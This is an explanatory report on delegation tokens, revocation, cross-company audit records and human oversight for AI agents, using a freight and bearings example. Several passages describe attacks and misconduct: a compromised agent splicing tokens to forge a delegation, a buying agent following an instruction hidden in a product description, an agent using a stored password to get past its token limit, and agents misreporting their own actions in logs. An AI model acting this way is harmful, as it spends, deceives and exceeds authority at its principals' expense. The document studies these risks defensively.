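Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, sets out ten requirements for delegation between companies. The first seven concern identity and authority:

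| Requirement | What a relying party must be able to do | In the freight booking |
|---|---|---|
| R1, recursive attenuation | Verify from the credentials alone that no step widened the authority | The carrier can see that €1,900 is within €2,000 |
| R2, cross-organisational verification | Check another organisation's credentials without a prior agreement about that interaction | The carrier has no contract with the manufacturer |
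| R3, no runtime callback | Decide without contacting the originating organisation at that moment | Bookings continue while the manufacturer's server is down |
| R4, proof of possession | Confirm that the caller holds the key tied to the credential | A copied token is useless |
| R5, principal binding | Verify that no agent along the way changed the principal | The selling agent cannot bill the manufacturer for another customer's truck |
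| R6, dual-axis authorisation | Require that both the agent's authority and the principal's own rights allow the action | The agent may redirect only orders that its principal owns |
| R7, bounded-staleness revocation | Verify withdrawn authority offline, and refuse if its information is too old | The carrier stops accepting a withdrawn token within a known time |

The other three cover audit records, compatibility with existing message formats and human approval at the moment of action.

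The list is one consultant's proposal. Anybody can submit a draft to the IETF, and the IETF's page for Reece's draft, dated 31 August 2026, lists it as an individual submission that belongs to none of the organisation's publication streams. The draft describes requirements without choosing a mechanism. The IETF (2026) also lists a patent disclosure that Reece filed in July against section 5 of the previous revision, and section 5 of the current revision contains the requirements. A company that wants to build on the list should find out what the patent claim covers. Even so, people proposing competing designs use the list to compare their work, and it is the clearest available account of what a carrier in this position needs.

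Token exchange doesn't meet R1 because, under its standard, recipients must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields. The nested "act" entries only record earlier actors. The carrier can see that the buying agent was involved earlier, but not that its limit was €2,000, so the carrier has to trust that the server that issued the latest token compared the limits.

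R5 fails for a related reason. A token exchange request can include one token for the principal and another for the acting agent, but the standard does not guarantee that both belong to the same job. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a flaw reported to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain can combine a principal's token from one job with an actor's token from another, and the server then signs a token for a delegation that never happened. A dishonest selling agent might use this to make a truck for a dairy company look like the pump manufacturer's, and the carrier would find a valid signature.

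### Drafts that try to close the gap

Several 2026 drafts replace the history with a chain that the carrier can check for itself. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, published one in September specifically to meet R1. The delivery agent would send the booking system all three tokens in the freight chain. The booking system then goes through these checks and refuses the booking at the first failure:

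1. Each token has a valid signature, and the first verifies under a key that the carrier trusts.
2. Each later token contains the correct fingerprint of the one before it. This stops an agent from swapping in a more generous parent.
3. The chain is no longer than the first token allows.
4. Each token's permissions and limits fall within its parent's.
5. No token has expired, and none outlives its parent.
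6. The delivery agent can prove that it holds the key named in the last token.
7. None of the tokens appears on the carrier's stored copy of the revocation list.
8. The booking itself falls within the last token's permissions and limits.

If the buying agent's token has a freight limit and the selling agent's token has none, the chain fails, because a missing limit would mean unlimited spending. A booking system must also refuse if it doesn't recognise a type of limit.

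Asor's draft requires a trusted key for the first token but doesn't specify whose key must sign the later ones, so a developer could build a checker that accepts a child token signed by somebody who never held its parent. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having each agent sign the next token with the key its own token is bound to. Asor's eight checks also don't compare the principal in one token with the principal in the next, so the token chain alone does not meet R5.

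Narrowing also doesn't limit total spending. The buying agent could give ten selling agents a freight limit of €2,000 each, and every chain would pass the check, although together they allow €20,000. Asor leaves it to the issuing system to limit how many child tokens a token can have. A firm that wants to cap total spending therefore needs a running total somewhere, such as at its bank or in its own purchasing system.

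This kind of chain also reveals every limit in it. If the first token contains the manager's €30,000 ceiling, the supplier will see that figure even though the order left it out, because the buying agent has to send the token to prove its authority. The manufacturer could avoid this by negotiating first and then having its own server issue a new token for exactly the agreed price, but the buying agent would have to contact the server for every deal.

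Other drafts use the same basic idea. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) lets a token holder create a narrower token offline, limiting which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the delegation chain in a web request header and requires the recipient to check every link. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifiable list of delegations to ordinary access tokens, but the draft expired in September.

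*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) gives the most direct comparison with the requirements, covering R1 to R9. It combines PEDIGREE, a chain of narrowing tokens, with the EMILIA Protocol, which records that a named person authorised an action. PEDIGREE meets R1 if the request carries all the parent tokens. For R5, EMILIA proves who gave the authorisation, and PEDIGREE proves that no agent changed the name afterwards. Neither design proves possession of a key, so a deployment needs something like DPoP underneath. Rampalli wrote PEDIGREE, and EMILIA's developer supplied part of the text on EMILIA, so the ratings are mostly self-assessments, though fairly candid ones.

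R2 is the hardest of the seven, and more cryptography won't fully solve it. As with a signed agent card, the carrier can check the signature but still has to decide whose key made it. Reece accepts that no mechanism removes this problem at first contact. But a company has to make that decision only once for each partner, because the partner can then sign each new key with the old one. Rampalli judges R2 achievable for low-stakes actions but still open for high-stakes ones between firms with no shared history. For the bearings order, a phone call to a number from an earlier invoice may be the best first check.

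Not everyone agrees that agents need new kinds of token. IDPro's *Assembly Required* argues that the industry has "an assembly gap" rather than a gap in standards, since OAuth, SPIFFE and WIMSE already work at enormous scale. The article describes the thinking behind *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that explains how to apply existing standards to agents. Its authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The draft has progressed further than its rivals. Its IETF page shows that the WIMSE group had adopted it and replaced it with a working-group document by 9 September.

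The assembly argument is probably right for a manufacturer and a supplier that have a contract and two authorisation servers that trust each other, but it is less convincing for the carrier. According to Sweeney, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues identifies the need for detailed delegation mechanics but leaves them to OAuth, and R1 and R5 fail in OAuth's token exchange.

Government work has started with the easier case, agents inside enterprises. In their February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a demonstration project focused mainly on these agents at the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency. They asked companies how an agent should prove its authority, how to handle delegation and how to link an agent's actions to a person's approval. They were considering standards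 including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, and planned to produce a practice guide with an example built in NIST's laboratories. They explicitly left external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work, so the project would not cover a case like Muse's access to Amazon.

Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026, and NIST said it would use them to decide whether to go ahead with the demonstration. Infosecurity Magazine's article, written after Amazon blocked Muse, still cited only the concept paper. The IETF moved faster. Its WIMSE group met to discuss agent authentication on 3 June, and later that month its OAuth group received a new charter that explicitly includes agents acting for users. By Sweeney's count, several dozen individual drafts now address part of the problem. No relying party can support them all, so agents that carry different kinds of chain may be unable to work together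 even if they both use A2A.

### Withdrawing authority in time

R3 and R7 are in tension. The carrier wants to check a token without calling the manufacturer, because a call takes time, fails when the manufacturer's server is down, and lets the manufacturer see whenever somebody uses its authority. But without a call, the carrier won't know that the manufacturer has withdrawn the token until it receives new information.

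The usual compromise is a status list, a signed file of withdrawn tokens that relying parties download at intervals. If a supplier refreshes its copy every 10 minutes and an agent can place a €1,000 order every 2 minutes, the supplier may accept five more orders, worth €5,000, when the manufacturer withdraws the agent's token just after a refresh. If the agent can order at that rate from each of four suppliers with equally old lists, the total could reach €20,000, and each supplier would see only its own €5,000 in orders.

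The manufacturer can reduce this loss by refreshing the list more often, slowing the agent down, lowering the limit on each order, or issuing tokens that expire quickly. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the tokens that agents use to act. With a two-minute token, the supplier in this example would accept one more order at most. But the agent has to fetch new tokens all day, so it now depends on the manufacturer's server, rather than the supplier doing so.

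R7 also requires the supplier to refuse orders when its list of withdrawn tokens is older than the agreed maximum. If the server that publishes the list fails for an hour, legitimate orders stop too. But if the supplier kept accepting orders, an attacker who can block the download could keep using a withdrawn token.

Sweeney's design instead routes every action through a delegation server, so the agent never holds the real login or token for an outside service. The server checks the agent's permission, uses the stored credential and returns only the result. When a user withdraws the agent's authority, the server can refuse its next request, along with requests from other agents whose permissions derive from the same one. This would suit Muse, whose users already trust Meta with their passwords. It is harder to arrange for three companies, because they would have to agree on whose server to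 use and would all have to stop work if it failed.

The two approaches can work together. R3 requires offline checking to be possible, but it doesn't forbid a call. A carrier could check small bookings offline and contact the manufacturer before accepting anything expensive or hard to reverse. For an order like the bearings, which takes hours to fulfil, a call lasting a fraction of a second adds almost no delay. Offline checking makes much more sense when an agent makes thousands of small requests, such as stock queries, and a late revocation does little harm.

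Reducing an agent's limit can cause more confusion than withdrawing its authority completely. Suppose a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, and the two agents then agree on $15,000. The buyer's agent is still genuine and still has authority to buy for the same company. The seller may hold a correctly signed, unexpired token for $20,000, while the buyer's records show that the limit was $10,000 at the time of the agreement. A list that only marks tokens as valid or withdrawn can handle this if the buyer withdraws the old token and issues a new one, and the seller checks the list again before accepting the deal.

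The safest time to check an agent's authority is therefore when it commits to a deal. A token checked at the start of the negotiation proves only what the agent could spend then. The seller can request a new token along with the final restatement of terms described in the previous section, and the buyer's server can issue it for the agreed sum under the current limit. This shortens the gap between check and commitment from possibly hours to seconds. The limit could still change in those seconds, so the companies need a contract term that settles whose version of the limit applies.

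### What valid credentials cannot show

An agent can pass every check and still make a bad purchase. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a product description, and the buying agent follows it and pays €30,000 for bearings worth €20,000. The agent is genuine, and the manager authorised it to spend €30,000. Attenuation would only have stopped it from spending more than that, and Reece excludes the misuse of legitimate authority from the requirements. Narrow permissions limit how much such an agent can lose, which is a good reason to set the limit close to the expected price.

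Credentials also cannot show that the agent lacks another way in. Suppose the buying agent has a token that allows orders up to €30,000, but the browser it uses also stores the purchasing manager's password for the supplier's web shop. The supplier could check the token correctly and reject an order for €40,000, and the agent could then log in as the manager and place the same order. Reece calls such access ambient authority. When an agent has it, a valid token does not prove that the agent acted only within the token's limits.

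The manufacturer can prevent this by running the agent in an environment without saved passwords, open sessions or other credentials, but the supplier can't verify that from outside. The supplier could require agents to log in with tokens instead of passwords, but it would first have to distinguish an agent using the manager's password from the manager. Amazon has the same problem with Muse, which enters the store with the customer's login.

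## What records are needed to reconstruct what happened across companies?

A valid token proves what an agent may do but doesn't record its actions. Suppose a truck delivers 4,000 bearings with metal shields to the pump factory on 12 March. The purchasing manager wanted rubber seals, because metal shields let water through. The manufacturer blames the supplier, the supplier blames the order, and the carrier says it collected the pallet named in its booking.

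As with the late delivery, each firm's log may be accurate and still not settle the dispute. The manufacturer's payment system, for example, records "payment executed" with a sum and a time, but not who wanted the bearings, who approved the price or which agents handled the order. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses the same entry as an example of a log that shows a payment was executed but not the intent, approval or delegation behind it.

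Better logging inside each firm wouldn't fix this. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a request for an IETF session on the subject, lists the tools companies already have. System logs record events on particular machines. Tracing systems follow a request from one service to the next, usually to find where it slowed down. Authorisation systems such as OAuth track permissions. A manufacturer could run all of these and still be unable to connect the manager's request for rubber seals with the pallet the carrier picked up, because the tools have no common way to link a person's wishes to another company's actions.

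Consumer businesses have the same problem. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, who gives her household's AI assistant the login for her frequent flyer account. The assistant redeems 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or somebody may have hijacked the account, but the airline can confirm only that the miles are gone.

### Who records what

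Kühlewind works at the telecoms company Ericsson and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German security research institute. In the September 2026 version of their architecture, no central observer watches the whole job. Each participant records its own part, and an auditor joins the records later. The architecture has four types of record:

- An interaction record contains an exchange with a person, such as a prompt, an approval or a refusal, or a conversation between agents. The manager's request for rubber seals belongs here.
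- An action record describes what happened at the point where a request took effect, such as the arrival of the order on the supplier's server.
- A delegation record states who passed which authority to whom, and within what limits. One would show that the selling agent may book freight for up to €2,000.
- An authorisation transition record describes a change in what an agent may do, with the permissions before and after and the event that caused the change.

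Transition records are necessary because authority can change during a job, as when the buyer in the previous section halved its agent's spending limit. In chronological order, these records would show which limit applied when the agents agreed on a price, if the two firms' clocks match.

A delegation record may need more detail than the draft's sample, which names the two agents, the permission and an expiry time. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a longer list from Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank, which includes the principal, the person who granted the authority, the limits on it, whether it is still valid and whether the recipient may pass it on. The carrier would care most about whether the authority could be passed on, because its delivery agent received its authority from the supplier's agent and not directly from the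 manufacturer.

Each agent passes an audit context with its requests so that the records can be joined. The context is a small set of identifiers carried in a web request's header or inside a token. It includes a trace ID, which stays the same for the whole job, and a parent ID, which identifies the previous event. It also names the acting agent, the principal it acts for and the earlier members of the chain. The W3C's Trace Context format already passes trace IDs between services, but Kühlewind and Birkholz say it needs extending to include identity, delegation and permissions.

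The principal's name matters most when one agent serves several people. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) describes an example from the internet company Cloudflare, in which a personal assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. A store that has only dealt with Ezra can't prove which client authorised a disputed purchase.

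The supplier's server might write this action record when the order for bearings arrives:

```json
{
  "event_id": "s1",
  "trace_id": "order-5512",
  "parent_id": "m3",
  "timestamp": "2027-02-22T09:14:07Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "buying-agent"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "purchasing-manager"},
  "action": {
    "target": "supplier-selling-agent",
    "operation": "place_order",
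    "item": "6204-2RS",
    "quantity": 4000
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["purchasing-manager", "buying-agent"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["bearings.order"],
    "expires_at": "2027-03-01T12:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The layout follows the draft's sample, which uses placeholder field names. The item and quantity are additions, because without them an auditor would learn that the buying agent placed an order but not what it ordered. A firm that adopts this kind of record has to decide which transaction details it may later need to prove.

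The draft is not fully consistent about who writes action records. Its overview assigns them to the agent and gives outside services a separate "service record". The later list of record types omits the service record and places the action record at the boundary where the call took effect. The receiving system's version is more useful to an auditor because it shows the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it.

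The records go to an audit store, which converts them to a common format and keeps them. The auditor later retrieves them and judges whether the agents did what the principal wanted and stayed within the authority they had at the time. The firms can use an outside store, or each can run its own and send copies of its records to the other's over the connection their agents already use. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the second arrangement requires more trust in each firm. But it has the advantage that the supplier would already hold the manufacturer's version of the order before anybody had a reason to change it.

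### Why an agent's own record is weak evidence

Suppose the selling agent writes in its log, "Asked the warehouse for rubber-sealed bearings." The entry may be wrong, since a language model can describe its own actions inaccurately. The supplier can avoid that error by having the software around the model record the actual request. But the supplier also runs that software and can edit the log after the manufacturer complains.

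A supplier can change its own log even if the log is digitally signed, because it has the signing key and can sign the altered version. The signature would only stop an outsider from forging the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz say an agent's record of its own actions is useful for monitoring but can't provide non-repudiation, meaning evidence that a party can't later deny.

*EP Architecture* (2026), another draft on evidence about agents' actions, adds that an operator may be unavailable rather than dishonest. The supplier might go bankrupt and shut down its servers before the case is over. The draft also sensibly says that ordinary logging is enough when all the agents belong to one trusted domain and no outsider will need proof. The manufacturer's stock-planning and warehouse agents would usually meet both conditions.

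The cheapest improvement is often a second record of the same event, kept by a firm with different interests. The carrier has little reason to protect the supplier, so its record of the booking is better evidence than another entry in the supplier's log. Kühlewind and Birkholz add two optional technical measures, attestation and transparency logs, which make a firm's own records harder to falsify.

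### Attestation

Attestation answers the question "Is this record authentic?" It provides signed evidence of which software produced the record and in what configuration.

The method depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash.

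In a typical setup, the supplier's server has a security chip with a private key that the supplier can't extract. As the server starts, it computes the hash of each program before running it and stores the hash in the chip. The chip later signs these hashes. A verifier, ideally at another organisation, compares them with the hashes of approved software and issues a signed result, which the supplier attaches to its audit record. The IETF's framework for this is Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS). A firm can also sign a statement about its own software, but that is much weaker attestation.

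Suppose the supplier replaces its logging program with one that leaves out failed orders. The new program has a different hash, so the verifier would detect the change. But the verifier would accept an approved program with a bug that confuses two part numbers. It would also accept a correct program that records false information it receives from another source.

Attestation can show which version of an agent was running, but not why the model chose metal shields. If the supplier rents the model from an AI vendor, the supplier's security chip can't check the vendor's servers, so the vendor would have to provide separate evidence.

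### Transparency logs

A transparency log answers a different question: "Did this record exist as claimed?" It is a list to which its operator can add entries, but from which nobody can remove or change an entry without detection. The log needs only the hash of each record, so the supplier can keep the contents private:

1. The supplier's software computes the record's hash and signs a statement containing it.
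2. The log's operator adds the statement to the list. Its software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one overall hash represents the whole list.
3. The operator returns a signed receipt. This contains the few hashes needed to calculate the overall hash from the supplier's statement. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so a list of a million entries needs only about 20.
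4. In a dispute, the supplier gives the auditor the record and the receipt. The auditor hashes the record, compares the result with the statement, recalculates the overall hash and checks the operator's signature.

If the supplier changed the part number in its record after the complaint, the hashes in the fourth step would no longer match, so the auditor could detect the change without trusting the supplier.

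The log's operator could keep two lists and show a different one to each firm. Outside witnesses can prevent this by regularly checking that entries have only been added and signing a hash of the whole list. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial product that uses such witnesses. Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest registering records with several logs and checking that they agree.

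A receipt proves only that a record existed when the log accepted it. If the supplier registers its record on 13 March, the day after the complaint, the supplier could have written it that morning. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want firms to register important records before they leave the firm's systems, or as soon as the network allows.

Registering a record promptly doesn't make it true. A dishonest firm could register two versions on the day of the order, one for rubber seals and one for metal shields, and later produce whichever helps. The public list would show only the two hashes, not the contents of the records, so an auditor could miss the second version. This is another reason for firms to exchange copies of their records at the time of the order.

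### Tracing the wrong bearings

The auditor of the bearings order collects seven records, all with the trace ID order-5512. In the part numbers, 2RS means rubber seals and 2Z means metal shields.

| Record | Parent | Kept by | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | None | Manufacturer | Interaction | The manager asks for 4,000 bearings with rubber seals |
| m2 | m1 | Manufacturer | Authorisation transition | The manager raises the buying agent's limit from €0 to €30,000 |
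| m3 | m1 | Manufacturer | Action | The buying agent sends an order for 4,000 of 6204-2RS |
| m4 | m3 | Manufacturer | Delegation | The buying agent lets the selling agent book freight for up to €2,000 |
| s1 | m3 | Supplier | Action | The supplier's server receives an order for 4,000 of 6204-2RS |
| s2 | s1 | Supplier | Action | The warehouse system receives the selling agent's request for 4,000 of 6204-2Z |
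| c1 | s2 | Carrier | Action | The booking system receives a request to collect 4,000 of 6204-2Z |

The auditor starts with the delivered pallet and follows the parent IDs backwards. The carrier's booking (c1) lists metal shields, so the carrier collected what the supplier asked for. The warehouse request (s2) also lists metal shields, but the order that reached the supplier (s1) was for rubber seals. The instruction therefore changed inside the supplier, after the order arrived and before the selling agent sent its request to the warehouse.

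The auditor then looks for evidence that the manufacturer agreed to the change. The selling agent might have found that rubber-sealed bearings were out of stock and offered the others instead. If the buying agent accepted, both firms should have an interaction record of the exchange. Neither does, which suggests the supplier made a mistake. The records may still not show why its agent made the substitution.

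The case is harder if the supplier's record of the incoming order (s1) names metal shields, because it then contradicts the manufacturer's record (m3). Transparency log receipts from 22 February could show that neither firm invented its version after the complaint, but not which version is right. The proof of possession described in the previous section doesn't settle this either, because it doesn't cover the contents of the order.

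A signature on the order itself would settle the dispute. If the buying agent signs every order, the supplier can only support its story by producing a signed order for metal shields, which it can't make without the agent's key. The order message shown earlier had no signature of this kind. For a company worried about disputes over what its agent ordered, adding one is probably more useful than attestation.

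This method would not have revealed the cause of the late delivery described in the first section, because every record would have shown 14 March. The auditor would also need to know how each firm defined "deadline", so it makes sense for records to identify the vocabulary or schema in use.

### Gaps in the chain

Suppose each of the three firms keeps a usable record of its part in 90% of orders, and that gaps at one firm are independent of gaps at the others. An auditor could then fully reconstruct about 73% of orders (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). With five firms, the figure falls to 59%. To reach 95% with three firms, each would have to keep a usable record about 98.3% of the time.

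Gaps in real records are unlikely to be independent. If the firms share a cloud provider and always lose records of the same orders, the auditor can reconstruct 90% of chains. If their gaps never coincide, the auditor can reconstruct only 70%. The share may be even lower for disputed orders, because a firm has the strongest motive to discard a record when something has gone wrong.

An auditor doesn't always need the full chain of records. In the dispute above, the supplier's two records locate the change even if the carrier's is missing. It also helps if both the sender and the recipient record each handover. If each does so 90% of the time, independently, at least one record exists for 99% of handovers, though a single record gives only one firm's account.

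Some steps may break the chain even when every firm tries to cooperate. In a comment on the proposal, Sweeney asked for guidance on recording delegation when part of the chain uses cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. The September version of the architecture doesn't provide this guidance. If the selling agent books the truck by logging in to the carrier's web portal with a password, the carrier may receive no trace ID.

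Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge several problems that their architecture doesn't solve. A hostile service can refuse to record what happened at its boundary. The auditor may notice that the carrier's record is missing, but can't recover what the carrier never wrote down. If the operators in every role collude, they can produce a consistent set of false records with valid receipts, which the transparency log would then preserve.

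The architecture does not align the model behind the agent, so a complete and accurate record may describe an agent that did something harmful. The architecture's purpose is to let people establish afterwards what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat using the same records to stop an agent during a job as out of scope.

### The privacy cost of joining records

The identifiers that let an auditor join records also let other people join them. For example, the audit context that reaches the carrier could reveal that the shipment began with a particular purchasing manager, passed through two agents and belongs to a larger job. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that the trace ID reveals that a workflow exists and roughly how large it is, the delegation chain reveals the earlier participants, and the parent IDs reveal the workflow's structure.

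Using the same trace ID with several companies can hurt a company commercially. If a manufacturer's buying agent requests quotes from two suppliers under the same trace ID, the suppliers could compare IDs, discover that they are competing for the same order, and coordinate their prices. The manufacturer could prevent this by using a separate trace ID for each supplier and keeping a private list of which IDs belong together.

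The risk to individuals is greater, because records of agents' work can contain a person's reasons as well as their actions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of somebody who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline would learn much less from the person's visit to its website. Flanagan's main worry is that services will use shared identifiers to connect a person's activities in different parts of their life.

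Identifying only the agent doesn't establish who gave a particular order, so the airline still can't resolve the dispute over Sarah's miles. If her agent presents the same key to every website, she also loses privacy because the sites can track her travel.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose several remedies. A firm can put only hashes in the transparency log and keep the prompts, messages and tool results in its own storage, where it can delete them later. Hashing alone may not hide a record that has few possible values. Someone who knows that a record contains only a part number and a quantity could hash every likely combination and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing prevents this. The log entry still reveals when something happened, so a competitor might be able to count a supplier's orders.

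Another remedy is to encrypt the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. Agents can also use a different identifier with each service, though Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this only where nobody needs to link the records. At a company boundary, a firm can replace the whole delegation chain with a meaningless code and keep the key to it in its own audit store. The carrier would then see the code instead of the names of the purchasing manager and the buying agent.

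The code seems the best fit for the bearings order, because the carrier doesn't need those names to move a pallet. But the auditor then depends on the manufacturer to reveal which names the code stands for, and the manufacturer could refuse or give a false answer. If the manufacturer registers a hash of the code and the names together when it issues the code, the auditor can detect a false answer by checking it against the hash, although the manufacturer could still refuse to answer.

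Websites may also need less identity information than they ask for. Flanagan points out that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which develops proof-of-personhood technology, published a framework with graduated levels of user identification. According to Biometric Update, sites could use it to hold users accountable without requiring everyone to disclose their identity. The companies were still inviting feedback and forming a working group.

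### Standing of the proposal

The architecture is an early proposal. Like many of the delegation drafts, it is an individual submission to the IETF, and it expires in March 2027 unless renewed. The specifications it proposes are still unwritten, including those for the exact format of each record and for passing audit context between companies.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want an IETF working group to do this. Birkholz (2026) circulated a draft charter in May, in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. Under the charter, the group would produce an architecture, data models, extensions to existing protocols and advice on deployment, but it would not set auditing policies. Laws and standards such as ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, would still determine what a firm must log and for how long. Thomas Fossati, an engineer at Linaro, commented that the proposal overlapped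 with at least four existing IETF groups, which he considered both good and bad.

On 6 July 2026, the IETF declined the first request for a session, and the request's document history doesn't include a reason. The session took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. According to the IETF's agenda, the 90-minute discussion included half an hour for comments on the proposed group's scope and charter, and presentations of particular solutions weren't allowed. The architecture talk covered privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. Flanagan's account of the meeting, published on 1 December, doesn't report a decision, so it remains unclear whether the IETF will form the group.

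Other proposals could lead to incompatible records. For example, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft that was due to expire on 24 November, defined five audit types and a package of evidence for regulators. If the manufacturer and the supplier choose different formats, an auditor can translate between them only if both formats contain the identifiers that link the records.

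NIST is also still working out what evidence to require. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that the agency received around 650 responses to the February concept paper described in the previous section. NIST has since decided to consider consumers' agents as well as those inside enterprises. It first aims to set baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated authority to them.

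Traefik Labs, which makes software that controls traffic between applications, planned to release its Sovereign Trust Plane by the end of September 2026. The product runs at a gateway that an agent's requests pass through, and it records each action the gateway allowed or refused, along with the person, agent and policy behind the decision. It puts hashes of these records in a transparency log, while the full records stay in storage the customer controls.

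A gateway is a good place to record requests because the agent doesn't write the record. But it can record only the traffic that passes through it. Help Net Security notes that a full investigation also needs the application's own records of the business outcome. In the bearings case, the supplier's gateway could show the request for metal shields, but investigators would need the warehouse's records to find out what its staff packed.

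Traefik says it has tested the product's credential exchange, which passes authority between systems, from end to end with two identity systems. The announcement includes no figures for how much the logging slows an agent down or what share of the agent's actions it records. A buyer could measure both in a trial by running a few hundred test orders through all three firms, changing a part number in some of them, and asking an outsider to find each change from the records alone.

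## How can people keep control when agents act across companies?

Good audit records would show why bearings with metal shields arrived at the pump factory, but they wouldn't have stopped the shipment. To prevent such a mistake, a person has to step in before the truck leaves, and the manufacturer can arrange this in several ways.

A company can give its buying agent an approval point, where the agent must wait for a person's decision before it acts. The purchasing manager then approves or refuses each order. The manager can instead watch the agent work and intervene if something looks wrong. The manager can also set limits in advance, such as "rubber seals only, at most €30,000, and ask me if the supplier proposes a change", and leave the agent alone while it stays within them.

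Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue for setting an agent's limits in advance. Their running example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of messages an hour. If the leader reads every reply before it is sent, the agent saves little work. If the leader only looks for patterns afterwards, the agent may already have sent unpublished results to a journalist. They therefore want the leader to write down rules and values beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, and to revise them after seeing what the agent did.

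The hard part is writing down what an experienced buyer would already know, for example that this factory's pumps stand in water. A capable model can use the fact that metal shields let water through only if somebody has told it where the pumps stand.

### What a person must know and be able to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for judging whether human oversight works. It was written partly in response to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In this framework, the overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and it must still be feasible to intervene.

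The wrong bearings could get past the purchasing manager at any of these points. The request for metal shields went from the selling agent to the supplier's warehouse, where the manager couldn't see it. If the supplier had sent a copy, the manager might have overlooked "6204-2Z" among forty order lines, or noticed it without knowing that 2Z means metal shields. A manager who understood it but wasn't authorized to cancel orders would have had to find somebody who was. After the truck left, even that person could only have refused the delivery.

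Each arrangement makes different demands on the manager:

| Arrangement | What the manager must know | What the manager must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What exactly the agent will do, and what will follow from it | Refuse or change the action, with enough time to check it |
| Supervising | What the agents are doing now, and what normal work looks like | Stop or redirect the work before it takes effect |
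| Setting limits in advance | Which mistakes are likely, and how much each could cost | Have software enforce the limits, and revise them after each job |

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes one way to enforce limits. A file lists the agents, their tools, their permitted behaviour and the points at which they need approval. Separate software checks each interaction against the file, so control doesn't depend on the agent limiting itself. The manufacturer could put such software around its own buying agent, but not around the supplier's selling agent.

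Gaube and colleagues also applied their framework to hiring and found that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. Two companies could easily do the same. The manufacturer may assume that the supplier checks part numbers before shipping, while the supplier assumes that the manufacturer checked them before ordering.

### What changes at the company boundary

The manufacturer can't shut down the selling agent, and it needs the supplier's consent to cancel a confirmed order. Data is even harder to take back than a payment, which a court could order the supplier to refund. Suppose the buying agent sends a drawing of an unreleased pump so that the selling agent can check whether the bearings fit. The manufacturer can ask the supplier to delete the file, but the selling agent may already have passed it to another firm. The manufacturer can't verify that every copy is gone, and a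 court couldn't undo what a competitor had already learned from the drawing.

Agents that work across companies are also harder to supervise. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible in systems with several interacting agents. When the system spans companies, the overseer also sees only one side of it.

The manufacturer therefore has full control only until its agent sends something out. The best place for an approval point is just before that, such as when the agent is about to place an order, accept changed terms or share a drawing.

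### How much work approval takes

Suppose a company's agents take 600 consequential actions a day. If a person needs four minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 40 hours a day, or the work of five full-time reviewers. If software sends only the riskiest 5% to a person, that person has 30 actions to check, which takes two hours.

The other 570 actions go ahead without a human check, and which actions those are depends on how the software measures risk. If it measures risk by price, it will let through many small purchases. At an average of €200, the 570 actions add up to €114,000 a day. It will also let through the pump drawing, because sending a file costs nothing. Better software might score several kinds of harm. But if six of the day's 600 actions are harmful and the software flags five, one still goes ahead without a check every day, or about 250 in a working year.

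Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested how well a language model could identify which of 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents needed a person's attention. To catch all of those, the model also had to send practically all the harmless ones to a person. Reviewers may disagree about what is risky, too. When Turan had a language model judge the same actions in different roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

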